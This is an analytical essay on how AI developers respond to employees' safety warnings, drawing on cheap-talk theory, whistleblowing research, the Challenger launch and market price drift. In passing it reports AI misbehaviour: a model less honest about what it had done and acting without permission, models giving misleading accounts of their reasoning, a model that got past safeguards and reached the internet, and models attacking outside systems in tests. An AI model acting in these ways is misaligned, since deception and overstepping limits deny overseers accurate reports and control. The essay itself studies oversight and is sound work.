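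### Slow responses to concerns that people could check

If AI developers are slow mainly because they cannot verify what staff tell them, they should respond quickly when somebody brings proof. The warnings of Shane Jones, a software engineer at Microsoft, give mixed evidence on this. In December 2023 Jones reported that he had found a way around the safeguards on DALL-E 3, an OpenAI image generator that Microsoft used in its own products. Microsoft referred him to OpenAI. He published an open letter asking OpenAI to withdraw the model, then took the letter down after Microsoft's lawyers asked him to. OpenAI said it had investigated his report immediately and found that his method did not get past its safety systems.

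Jones wrote to American politicians in January 2024. In March he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection regulator, and to Microsoft's board, saying the company's image tool, Copilot Designer, produced violent and sexual images in response to ordinary requests. Within days of the publicity, Microsoft blocked some of the requests he had described.

Whether Jones had defeated the safeguards in December was open to dispute, because it depended on what counted as a safeguard. The images were much easier to check, since anyone, including a manager who doubted him, could type the same request and see the result within minutes. The speed of the change in March suggests that publicity or a regulator's attention mattered more than any new proof.

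Outside security researchers had similar trouble with OpenAI in 2026, by their own account. According to 凤凰网, the security company Hacktron told OpenAI in July that it had found a way into its systems. OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, first replied with a scornful message about the lengths the researchers had gone to. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September, researchers at the non-profit Objective-See Foundation reported a flaw that exposed a user's private chats. They say their report made no progress through the official channel, so one of them contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, who responded promptly. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw and says that it acts immediately on vulnerabilities that researchers report.

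These researchers were outsiders with technical demonstrations, so we can infer little from their experience about how managers treat a colleague's hunch. But it weakens the idea that slow responses need a special explanation based on soft information, because these reports offered about as much hard evidence as such reports can.

### Early action and false alarms

OpenAI has sometimes acted before it had proof. In 2020, an app called Replika was using one of OpenAI's language models to power chatbot companions. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, was alarmed that emotionally vulnerable people were relying on them. She tested the model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found some of its answers disturbing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries recount that colleagues then argued in memos and on Slack. Some thought the risk was too great, and others thought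 adults should be free to do as they liked.

OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its technology for adult content. The reporters don't say how much Krueger's concern contributed to either step. If it did, OpenAI acted on a few test conversations and staff judgement, about four years before the GPT-4o episode. But in October 2025 OpenAI said it would allow erotic conversations for adults, after Altman said the company had reduced the serious mental health risks.

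In 2024, OpenAI gave outside testers early access to a more humanlike voice feature for ChatGPT and noticed that they thanked the chatbot more often. When the testing ended, some told it "I'll miss you." This was vivid but soft evidence that voices might make people emotionally dependent. OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology then surveyed more than 4,000 users and ran a month-long study of 981 people.

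They found that the voice feature made no difference. People who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, although lonely or distressed people may use it more. The testers' remarks had pointed to a real issue, emotional attachment, but to the wrong cause. If OpenAI had withdrawn the voice feature because of those remarks, it would have given up a product without removing the problem.

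OpenAI took the most expensive early action soon after the Hugging Face attack. On 7 August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI was holding back a new model because it could not rule out that the model had dangerous hacking abilities. The company's internal rules already defined a "Critical" level of hacking ability, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, rated it Critical and strengthened its protections against misuse.

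In this case, uncertainty was enough to delay a release, and the concern proved correct within four weeks. The GPT-4o testers had no comparable rule to appeal to. In April 2025, managers had to decide both how likely a fault was and whether that kind of fault should stop a release. In August 2026, they had settled the second question in advance.

Seven weeks later OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra altogether, as Ray (2026) reported on 28 September in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, and they had test results to support them. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, cites OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, who said that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two kinds of test. It was less honest with users about what it had done,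 and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

The company gave up something valuable, since the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks unaided. The decision also marks a change in how OpenAI uses tests for deception. In its 2025 account of the GPT-4o update, the company said it used them mostly to track progress, not to block launches, but sixteen months later poor results on such tests helped to stop a launch.

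### Fears about unreleased models

A dispute that became public in November 2026 has no outcome yet. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe the most powerful internal models can be released safely. The models have become hard to control in tests, and some give misleading accounts of their own reasoning. Some insiders think researchers can fix these problems, but others doubt it and want companies to stop training new models entirely.

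An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It added that it had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. Several employees still said they feared that executives would put profits first.

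Two dozen sources are a lot for a report of this kind, but they are not independent. Colleagues see the same test results and talk to one another, so much of their agreement may come from a few findings. Mills also does not say how many employees think the models are safe enough. On a related question, Korbak and colleagues note that 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition about slowing AI development. A person can support that petition without believing that any existing model is too dangerous to release.

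The outcome may also be hard to interpret. If a company releases one of these models and it causes serious harm, the employees will seem to have been right. But if the company keeps the model internal and nothing happens, nobody will know whether releasing it would have harmed the public. Executives might then seem to have overreacted, even if their decision prevented harm.

### Comparing the cases with the predictions

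Simple inattention does not explain the two best-documented cases. OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts about GPT-4o before rejecting them, and its executives answered the emails about monitoring. In both cases a launch was close or the schedule was tight, as the attention explanation predicts. But the reported answer to the emails suggests that the executives thought the drawbacks of delay were too great. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, gave the same explanation for the company's weak security in a post that AsiaOne quoted. He wrote that AI leaders facing competition "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

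Inattention better explains why the security report sat in OpenAI's official channel until its authors contacted people they knew. It could also partly explain the slow response to ChatGPT's effects on vulnerable users. The company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of distress in conversations.

The longer history of sycophancy offers some support for the idea that evidence spreads gradually. By April 2025, top executives had seen strange emails from users, researchers were studying emotional reliance, and testers disliked the tone of HH, so each group had part of the evidence. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI began to connect this evidence only after the rollback, the study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and further reports from users. However, nobody has shown that the managers who approved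 HH were unaware of the emails or the research.

Developers have most often acted suddenly, after a concern was confirmed. OpenAI withdrew HH after users complained, paused training after the Hugging Face attack and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after poor test results. Microsoft blocked requests after Jones went public. This pattern is consistent with the prediction that managers give soft evidence too little weight. But managers who weighed all the evidence correctly could have acted the same way, because an attack on another company is far stronger evidence than an email.

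OpenAI's changing use of deception tests and the speed with which it held back GPT-6.1 Astra both fit the prediction that companies respond faster as they learn which concerns matter. But public pressure was also much greater by then. A few days before cancelling Astra, OpenAI had disclosed that its latest model had got past new safeguards and reached the internet, and it had again paused training of its most advanced models. A company in that position might cancel a release to protect its reputation, whatever its managers had learned about deception.

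The reports contain almost nothing on whether managers trusted some employees more than others.

### The problem of selected cases

Slow responses are more likely to become known, because they give a flaw more time to do visible damage. The average delay in these cases is therefore a poor estimate of the typical response time.

Suppose staff at AI developers raise 100 concerns about real flaws. Companies deal with 80 of them in two days and the other 20 in 60 days, so the average delay is

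(80 × 2 + 20 × 60) / 100 = 13.6 days

If each flaw has a 1% chance per day of causing an incident that reporters later uncover, a flaw that lasts two days has about a 2% chance of causing one, and a flaw that lasts 60 days has about a 45% chance (1 − 0.99⁶⁰). Reporters would find, on average, between one and two of the quick cases and about nine of the slow ones. The average delay in the cases they found would be about 51 days, almost four times the true average, even if they described every case accurately.

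The choice of whom to interview adds to the problem. An employee whose warning failed may want to tell a journalist, while one whose manager promptly fixed a fault has little reason to. Warnings that managers ignored and that turned out to be wrong are also unlikely to make news. The study of ChatGPT's voice, which involved 981 people, is public mainly because OpenAI decided to investigate the concern, and most concerns do not lead to a study of that size.

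Companies can distort the sample in the other direction by publicising the times they were careful. OpenAI told the White House that it planned to delay Astra, and its head of safety systems gave an interview about cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. It had no similar reason to announce that executives had turned down a request for better monitoring. Zeff called the cancellation a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release for safety reasons, but a company can drop a model before anyone outside knows it exists.

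The cases also do not represent AI developers in general. 凤凰网 reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models attacked outside systems during tests, but the staff warnings described here came almost entirely from OpenAI. That may be because OpenAI handles warnings worse than its competitors, or because more of its current and former employees talk to reporters.

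## What happens to a concern on its way to the people who decide?

Studies of drift measure delay from the moment a company publishes its news. A safety concern at an AI developer begins much earlier, when one person notices something. That person has to decide whether to mention it and how to word it, and one or more managers may then have to pass it on before it reaches anyone who can stop a release. Each of them may have something to lose by raising it. Much of the delay can therefore occur before the decision-makers hear of the concern, and research on drift does not cover that stage.

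The documented cases show little about what happens to concerns on their way to decision-makers, because most involve concerns that reached them. The GPT-4o testers told OpenAI they were uneasy, and the employees worried about monitoring emailed its top executives. An engineer who had the same worry and kept quiet would have left no record.

### How differing aims make warnings vague

People may make a warning vague even when nobody would punish them for giving it. The standard explanation comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), a mathematical model of cheap talk. In the model, a sender who knows something sends a message about it to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. If the two want different actions, the sender reveals only a range that the truth lies in.

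Suppose an engineer has found a fault and only the engineer knows how bad it is. To the manager, any delay from zero to ten weeks is equally likely to be justified. The engineer worries more about harm and always wants one week more than the manager would. If the manager believed the engineer's figures, the engineer would say "six" when the fault justified five. A manager who expected this would subtract a week, the engineer would add another, and the figures would soon mean nothing.

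An engineer can still report honestly using two vague words. Suppose "minor" means a fault that justifies a delay of up to three weeks, and "serious" means one that justifies three to ten. The manager responds with the midpoint of the range, which is 1.5 weeks for "minor" and 6.5 for "serious". An engineer with a two-week fault wants a three-week delay, which is closer to 1.5 than to 6.5, so the engineer says "minor". One with a four-week fault wants five weeks and says "serious". One with a three-week fault wants four weeks, which is 2.5 weeks from either response, so engineers on both sides of that boundary gain nothing by lying.

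The general formula, as *On the Price of Transparency* (2023) gives it, puts the boundaries between N messages at

k(i) = i/N + 2bi(i − N)

where b is the gap between the two people's aims and the whole range runs from 0 to 1. With two messages the boundary is 1/2 − 2b. In the example b is 0.1, so the boundary is 0.3, or three weeks.

A wider gap leaves room for fewer messages. By the thresholds in *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025), N messages can work only if b is below 1 / [2N(N − 1)]. For a range of ten weeks, this gives:

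| Extra delay the engineer wants | Largest number of useful messages |
|---|---|
| None | No limit |
| Less than 0.42 weeks | 4 or more |
| 0.42 to 0.83 weeks | 3 |
| 0.83 to 2.5 weeks | 2 |
| 2.5 weeks or more | 1, which tells the manager nothing |

An audience can make communication less precise. In one example from the same paper, a witness to the conversation widens the effective gap from b to b + b². A gap of 0.80 weeks becomes 0.86, enough to reduce the number of useful messages from three to two. An engineer might therefore be vaguer in a launch meeting than in private.

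Vague messages leave both the engineer and the manager worse off than exact ones would. With two messages, the manager's typical error is about 1.8 weeks, according to a formula in *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), compared with 2.9 weeks with no message. If the engineer could credibly promise to report the exact truth, the manager would make no error. The engineer would gain too, because the delay would always be one week shorter than the engineer wants, whereas with vague messages it typically misses by about two weeks.

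The model also gives a reason to be careful about blaming managers. A manager who gives only 6.5 weeks to a fault that deserves ten has responded correctly to the word "serious", which also covers faults that deserve four weeks. But anyone who looks back at the fault will think the manager underreacted.

Messages can always end up carrying no information, whatever the gap between engineers' and managers' aims. Engineers have no reason to word warnings carefully if managers ignore them, and managers are right to ignore carelessly worded warnings. Two companies with similar staff and aims could therefore settle into very different habits.

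The theory is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. In laboratory versions of the game, Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang found in 2006 that senders revealed more than the theory predicts. Colleagues also deal with one another repeatedly, which can make honesty worthwhile, but *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) found that in such lasting arrangements the receiver benefits more from truth-telling than the sender does.

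### Why layers of management favour numbers

A concern may pass through several managers, which can affect whether anyone looks for it. Stein imagines a loan officer in Little Rock who runs a small independent bank. The officer is sure to have money to lend, so it is worth finding out which local borrowers are honest. If the bank belongs to a large group, head office may decide that prospects are better in Tulsa and cut Little Rock's funds. The officer can't prove what the research revealed, so it is wasted, and an officer who expects this will do less of it.

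In the formal model, each local manager has two projects, which are equally likely to be good or bad, and two units of money. Suppose a good project earns 10 with both units and 6 with one, and a bad project earns 2 with one. A manager who can't tell them apart gives each project one unit and earns 8 on average. A manager who can tell them apart gives both units to the good project whenever the other is bad, and earns 9 on average, so the knowledge is worth 1. If there is an even chance that head office will take the money away, the knowledge is worth 0.5, and the manager has less reason to acquire it.

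Hard information has the opposite effect. A manager who can prove that local projects are good may win extra money from head office, so people in a large company may work harder at research than they would in a small one. But if staff can turn soft information into hard by documenting it, Stein expects them to do "too much report-writing and not enough soft-information production".

This implies that staff at an AI developer with several layers of management will stop following up hunches and spend the time on tests that fit in a launch report. The company would then get no warning, because nobody would have looked closely enough to give one. The model also implies that people will work hardest on evidence that helps their own unit. A product team has good reason to run a user trial, but nobody has an equally strong reason to measure whether the AI flatters people unless the company makes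 it somebody's job.

Bank mergers fit the theory. Stein cites research showing that merged banks tend to lend less to small businesses, and that the loans they give up would have been profitable on average. Garrett's *Segment information production and the diversification discount* tested the theory on a broad sample of companies from 1985 to 2003, using spending on research and advertising as a sign of soft information. Companies that spent more were less likely to have several divisions, although some other results were mixed. The measure is crude, since research spending can also produce plenty of hard data.

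Safety staff have different incentives from loan officers. The managers Stein describes want more money for their own projects, so head office discounts their good news. An engineer who objects to a release brings bad news and usually gains nothing from it. Having nothing to gain ought to make the objection more credible, but it also gives the engineer less reason to object.

### When silence means little

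Fear of punishment can stop warnings completely. In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019) analyse a situation where somebody in charge relies on unverifiable reports and the person accused can retaliate.

Suppose a board relies on an engineer to report a manager who is hiding a fault. If the board steps in only after a report, the manager can infer from any intervention that the engineer spoke. The manager can then threaten to wreck the engineer's career if the board ever steps in. If the threat works, the engineer says nothing and the board does nothing, so the manager never has to carry it out.

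A board that responds too predictably to reports may therefore stop receiving them. Chassang and Padró i Miquel propose that the board sometimes step in without a report and sometimes not step in after one. Suppose the manager gains 8 by hiding the fault, and punishing the engineer would cost the manager 50, perhaps because of the risk of a lawsuit. If the board also reviews one release in five at random, the manager has a 20% chance of having to either punish an engineer who kept quiet or admit that the threat was empty. The expected cost of carrying out the threat is 0.2 × 50 = 10, which is more than the 8 gained by hiding the fault, so the manager no longer benefits from making it.

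A manager often loses less than that by retaliating, and may lose very little by giving somebody dull work for a year. If the manager loses only 10 by punishing someone, the board would have to review more than 80% of releases at random to make the threat unprofitable. Under this solution, the board also sometimes does not respond immediately to a true report, so a company that protected its staff this way could look slow from outside.

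More generally, the theory implies that a lack of complaints is poor evidence of safety when people are afraid to complain. In an earlier invented example, 2% of models have a serious flaw, and each engineer objects to 60% of flawed models and 10% of sound ones. The table compares the company in that example with one where only a tenth of the engineers who would object dare to do so, which lowers the rates to 6% and 1%.

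| What the manager hears | Chance of a flaw if engineers speak freely | Chance of a flaw if nine in ten objectors keep quiet |
|---|---|---|
| One engineer reviews the model and doesn't object | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| Ten review it and none objects | About 1 in 160,000 | 1.2% |
| Ten review it and two object | 0.1% | 33% |

In the frightened company, the estimated risk hardly changes if all ten engineers stay silent. Two objections out of ten are reassuring if people speak freely, but if most are afraid to, the same two objections put the risk well above the 20% threshold for delay in the earlier example. A manager who doesn't realise that staff are afraid would therefore underestimate the risk.

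These figures are based on the assumption that fear silences every would-be objector equally. Each objection deserves even more weight if only the most certain engineers still speak, and less if the only people who still speak are those who object to everything.

### How often employees keep quiet

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 employees and found that most had kept quiet about something that concerned them. Institute for PR's *Employee Silence and Upward Communication* puts the figure at 85% and notes that the interviewees worked in diverse industries and had been in their jobs for an average of four years.

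Milliken and colleagues found that employees' most common reason for staying silent was a more ordinary worry than dismissal. They feared that others would see them negatively, which might damage relationships they valued. The belief that speaking up would make no difference came third, according to NYU Stern's *Professor Frances Milliken and Professor Elizabeth Morrison's joint research on employee silence* (2015). We would expect that belief in a workplace where managers ignore messages and staff have stopped sending useful ones.

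Forty interviews can't establish how common silence is. NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence* also gives a figure of 85%, but it comes from interviews with working MBA students, who may be the same people. Anyone who has worked for several years has probably let at least one concern pass, so the figure is better evidence of how familiar the experience is than of how many serious warnings companies lose. The same article cites a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly.

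In *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), James Detert and Amy Edmondson studied the beliefs behind employees' silence. They interviewed nearly 200 people at a large high-technology company, then tested their findings in further studies of working adults. Many employees followed unwritten rules, such as not going over the boss's head and not embarrassing the boss in public, that they had never checked against their current manager's behaviour. These beliefs helped predict who kept quiet even after the researchers controlled for other features of the employees and their workplaces.

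One of the rules was that people should not raise a problem until they have solid data or a solution. This rule matters most for soft information. An engineer who follows it will not mention an odd feeling, even to a manager who would have welcomed it, and will report the problem only once they have hard evidence. The manager then hears only warnings that come with evidence, and may conclude that vague worries are rare.

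The survey behind *Speaking Truth to Power* (2019) is more encouraging. The largest group of respondents thought they would probably get support if they raised a risk. But 17% of junior employees expected punishment, and senior managers were more optimistic than junior staff about the results of speaking up with an idea. Executives who judge from their own experience may therefore underestimate how much people are holding back. Research by Elizabeth Morrison and Kelly See, as summarised by NYU Stern, found that employees who feel powerless are more likely to keep quiet, but much less so if they think their supervisor is open to input.

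Nobody appears to have measured how much employees at AI developers keep concerns to themselves. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) identifies self-censorship by employees as an obstacle to outside reviews of these companies. It also cites research suggesting that staff sometimes tell a reviewer things they have not told senior management.

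### The Challenger launch decision

The best-known example of a danger that engineers could not prove is the one that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, held a telephone conference with NASA managers. Forecasters expected a temperature of around freezing at the Florida launch site the next morning. The engineers feared that the cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints. Hot gas escaping through a joint could destroy the shuttle.

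Thiokol recommended that NASA not launch below 53°F (12°C), the O-ring temperature on the coldest flight so far. After that flight, engineers had found more soot behind a seal than ever before. They also had laboratory results showing that an O-ring at 100°F kept contact with the metal when the gap widened, while one at 50°F had not regained contact after ten minutes.

The engineers could not show what would happen at 30°F, because no shuttle had flown in such cold. Gas had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F, and NASA's managers pointed out that this seemed to contradict the argument that cold made the seals less safe. Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who knew most about the seals, later testified that NASA asked him to quantify his concern and he could not, and that he could say only that a colder launch was "away from goodness".

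Lawrence Mulloy, who managed NASA's booster programme, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's staff then left the call to talk privately for about half an hour. Jerald Mason, a senior manager, told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers reversed the recommendation over their engineers' objections. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people on board died.

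Boisjoly told the presidential commission investigating the disaster that the engineers had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe. Normally Thiokol had to show that launching was safe. Lund gave similar testimony. The change mattered because the evidence about the seals was inconclusive, so doubt that would normally have stopped the launch was not enough to delay it.

In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used data from before the Challenger disaster to estimate the chance of a catastrophic joint failure. They put it at 13% or more at 31°F, compared with about 2% at 60°F. These estimates were far from proof, but waiting for warmer weather would have reduced the risk by about 11 percentage points. Waiting was therefore worthwhile if losing the shuttle and its crew was more than about nine times as bad as a delay.

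The engineers also had a stronger case than they presented. The commission found that the discussion had focused on flights with damaged seals, which had happened in both warm and cool weather. When the commission included the undamaged flights, it found that seals had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage was about 1 in 300. Choosing the cut-off after seeing the data makes the pattern look somewhat stronger than it is.

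Edward Tufte, an expert on statistical graphics, argued in 1997 that a good chart of all the flights would have made the danger obvious. Boisjoly and three co-authors replied in 2002 that the engineers did not have all the temperatures they would have needed. The engineers had one evening to turn a judgement into numbers, and a judgement may be right even if people can't quantify it that quickly.

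The NASA officials who made the final decision also never learned that the engineers had objected. Mulloy regarded the matter as settled once Thiokol had signed a recommendation to launch, and only the company's approval reached them.

#### Did managers break the rules or follow them?

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced how engineers and managers had found damage to the seals on earlier flights, analysed it and judged it acceptable. Each safe return made it easier to accept a little more damage the next time, a process she called the normalisation of deviance. She rejected the idea that managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. NASA's reviews normally required quantitative arguments. Thiokol's engineers shared that standard, and under it a hunch about cold weather did not count as evidence.

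Others put more blame on individuals. The presidential commission had concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their minds at NASA's urging and to accommodate a major customer. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation, and his memoir *Truth, Lies, and O-Rings* (2009) treats the decision as a failure by people who had heard a clear warning. Boisjoly's testimony that the burden of proof was reversed is also hard to reconcile with an ordinary review, although Vaughan replied that NASA routinely attacked contractors' arguments, whatever they recommended.

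Vaughan's account explains why NASA's managers thought the engineers' case for danger was weak, but it is less successful at explaining why they treated a weak case as a good reason to launch. The commercial pressure helps to explain this, and is compatible with Vaughan's account.

Before both the Challenger launch and the GPT-4o release, people with relevant experience felt uneasy, and the available numbers did not clearly support them. But Thiokol's engineers named the part they expected to fail and the condition that would cause it, whereas OpenAI described testers who felt the model was slightly off. Like the OpenAI cases, Challenger is also a selected case, because we remember it for how it ended.

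### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, OpenAI staff had reason to consider the personal risks of safety work after the company dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, the three wrote that communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They argued that if conduct that was normal in September could get someone dismissed in October, nobody would know what was allowed.

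Two of the fired safety team members say that OpenAI objected to their contacts with outsiders. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face attack. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports his account that the company told him, verbally and not in writing, that he was fired because of how he had communicated with METR. In a post quoted by NPR, Balesni says OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any company secrets.

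Wang says the company gave her access to an executive's email for recruiting, and that she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but they did not. According to the letter, she later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI said its dismissals of three safety researchers "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company's statement that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. A research leader told staff in a memo that "we do not terminate employees for raising concerns" and that the company strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations.

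The company has not published details of what the three did. It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct and did not link the dismissals to their communication with METR. It told NPR that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests this work was part of the complaint. The two statements don't quite contradict each other, but an employee would learn little from them about whether it was safe to talk to METR.

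Staff could become more cautious even if OpenAI's account is accurate. They don't know what the investigation found, and the company may have good legal or personal reasons not to tell them. An employee who thinks there is even a 20% chance that the dismissals were a punishment has a reason to say less, because a correct warning mostly benefits other people, while the employee alone risks losing a job.

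The evidence that people became afraid is thin. It comes from three people who had just lost their jobs and were in dispute with the company, and nobody has published a survey of those who stayed. Mills's article shows that people familiar with the debates at OpenAI were still talking to a reporter in November, though they may be less frank with their managers. The dispute is also mostly about contact with outsiders, so it is not a straightforward case of a manager retaliating against an engineer who reported a fault. If the number of internal warnings fell after October, that could reflect either fear or safer models.

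### Managers who delay bad news

One could reply that markets depend on biased people too. In *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?* (2009), S.P. Kothari, Susan Shu and Peter Wysocki examined whether company managers delay releasing bad news. If managers release good news as it arrives but hold back bad news, investors will already know much of the good news by the time of a formal announcement, and the bad news will be a larger shock. They looked at dividend announcements and managers' earnings forecasts and found that prices did move more after bad news than after good.

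The evidence is indirect, because nobody recorded when the managers learned the news, and some bad news may have been more important. But it supports the idea that managers delay bad news on average. People who pass on information in markets also face pressure. William Mayew found in 2008 that companies were more likely to let analysts ask questions on earnings calls if those analysts had recommended the shares.

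Companies and markets both have biased messengers, but studies of drift leave out the messenger's delay. Suppose a manager learns in January that a product has failed and announces it in April. The share price falls 8% on the day and another 2% over the next 60 days. A drift study would find that 20% of the price response was late, but would leave out the three months in which investors didn't know about the failure. An engineer who waits three months to raise a concern is like the manager who stays silent from January to April, so that delay corresponds to the silence and not to the 2% drift.

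Investors also have better ways to interpret silence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes models of cheap talk from models in which people can withhold information but cannot falsify it. Audited sales figures are closer to the second kind. If investors know a company has such a figure and could publish it, they can treat a refusal as a bad sign. A company with reasonable sales is then better off publishing, so that investors don't mistake it for one with terrible sales. Listed companies must also report regularly, which limits how long managers can hide a failure that affects the accounts.

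An AI developer's managers can't draw the same conclusion from an engineer's silence. Most engineers who say nothing have nothing to report, and one who does have a concern may be unable to prove it. Investors waiting for a late earnings report, by contrast, know that a report is due.

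## What corrects a late price, and does an AI developer have an equivalent?

When a share price is slow to reflect public news, anyone who notices can make money by trading, and their trades push the price towards its correct level. An engineer who thinks managers have underestimated a danger can't correct them this way and has to persuade them.

### How one trader moves a price

Suppose a company's shares trade at $100 before it reports strong earnings. The news makes them worth $105, but the price rises only to $103. A trader who has worked this out buys at $103, and doesn't have to persuade the sellers that the shares are worth more. Large purchases use up the shares on offer at $103, so the price might reach $104 before most investors have studied the report. If everyone can see from the next report, three months later, that business is still strong, the price reaches $105 and the trader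 has made about 2%.

Traders have more reason to correct a price when the next report is due soon. A 2% profit in three months is equivalent to about 8% a year, but the same profit over three years is less than 0.7% a year. Few traders would bother to correct an error if they had no idea when others would see it.

According to *Warp speed price moves* (2026), investors before 2016 could still make significant profits by trading ten seconds after an earnings announcement. Competition for such profits has since made prices adjust faster.

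### Why some errors last

Trading costs can explain why traders leave a pricing error uncorrected, but not why other investors make the error. If buying and selling a share costs 2.5%, nobody gains by correcting a 2% error. *Implications of Transaction Costs for the Post–Earnings Announcement Drift* (Ng, Rusticus and Verdi, 2008) found that prices responded less to earnings news at first, and drifted more afterwards, in companies whose shares were expensive to trade. But in the laboratory markets of *Trading Frictions and the Post-Earnings-Announcement Drift* (2021), a trading fee combined with a ban on short selling and on buying with borrowed money weakened the first response without materially changing the drift.

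Prices that are too high are harder to correct, because short sellers have to pay a fee to borrow the shares. Small short sellers also lack the money to push a price down by themselves. *How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage?* describes how some get round this by investigating a company, betting against it and then publishing what they found. These traders have to persuade other people, but they profit if they succeed.

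A trader who is right about a mispricing can also run out of money before it corrects. Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, imagine identical contracts on German government bonds that cost 240,000 marks in London and 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader who buys in London and sells in Frankfurt makes 5,000 marks when the prices meet. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000, the trader immediately owes the exchange 5,000 marks, and a trader who can't pay has to close the position at a loss.

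The problem is worse for professionals who invest other people's money, because clients may withdraw it after a loss. For a fund that has invested everything, Shleifer and Vishny's model gives

F₂ = F₁ × [a × r + (1 − a)]

where F₁ and F₂ are the fund's money before and after, r is the value of its investments as a fraction of what they were worth at the start, and a measures how strongly clients respond to results. If a is 2 and the investments lose 10%, F₂ is F₁ × (1.8 − 1), or 80% of F₁. The fund has lost 10% on its trades and another 10% to withdrawals. It therefore has least money when the price is furthest from its correct level and the possible profit is largest. The clients are not being foolish, since they can't tell bad luck from bad judgement.

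All these limits are tighter in small companies. Their shares cost more to trade, and a trader can't buy many without moving the price. A 2% error is worth $2,000 to someone who can buy $100,000 of shares and $1 million to someone who can buy $50 million, so only the larger profit would pay for much research. *When Price Charts Rhyme* (2026) found the same pattern in a different kind of predictable return. It scored shares by how closely their price charts resembled past charts. The gap in annual returns between shares with the best and worst scores was 42% among the smallest companies and 5% among the largest.

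The drift that Wu and colleagues found after new answers on earnings calls is an exception, because it also appeared in large companies whose shares are cheap to trade. Investors may have been slow to react there because it is hard to recognise what is new in a long conversation.

### What an engineer lacks

Investors can see a share's price throughout the trading day, so they know how far it is from their own valuation. An engineer who raises a concern usually can't see whether managers have increased their estimate of the risk from 2% to 11% or left it unchanged. Colleagues who share the concern can't see the estimate either, so they may not realise that it leaves out their evidence.

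The rewards also differ, since traders make the most money when they are right and nearly everyone else is wrong. An engineer who is right about an unpopular concern may get some credit later, but risks annoying colleagues now, even if nobody retaliates. Owning shares in the company doesn't fix this. Dina (2026) reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on its first day of trading. Many therefore presumably still have a lot of money in the company, which gives them a reason to prevent a disaster that would ruin it, but also a reason to dislike delays that might lower the share price.

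An engineer also usually has no set date when a concern will be confirmed or refuted. OpenAI noticed the sycophancy of its April 2025 update within two days, but the wider harm took months to become clear. Other concerns, such as whether a model hides its real aims, might never be clearly resolved. An engineer whose warnings have not yet come true may lose credibility, much as the fund in Shleifer and Vishny's model loses clients.

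### Belief without action

An engineer who convinces everyone of a safety concern still needs the people in charge to act. A trader can act alone, and competition is a reason to hurry, because others may buy first and take the profit. Competition may discourage an AI developer's leaders from acting, because if they hold back a model, a competitor may take their customers.

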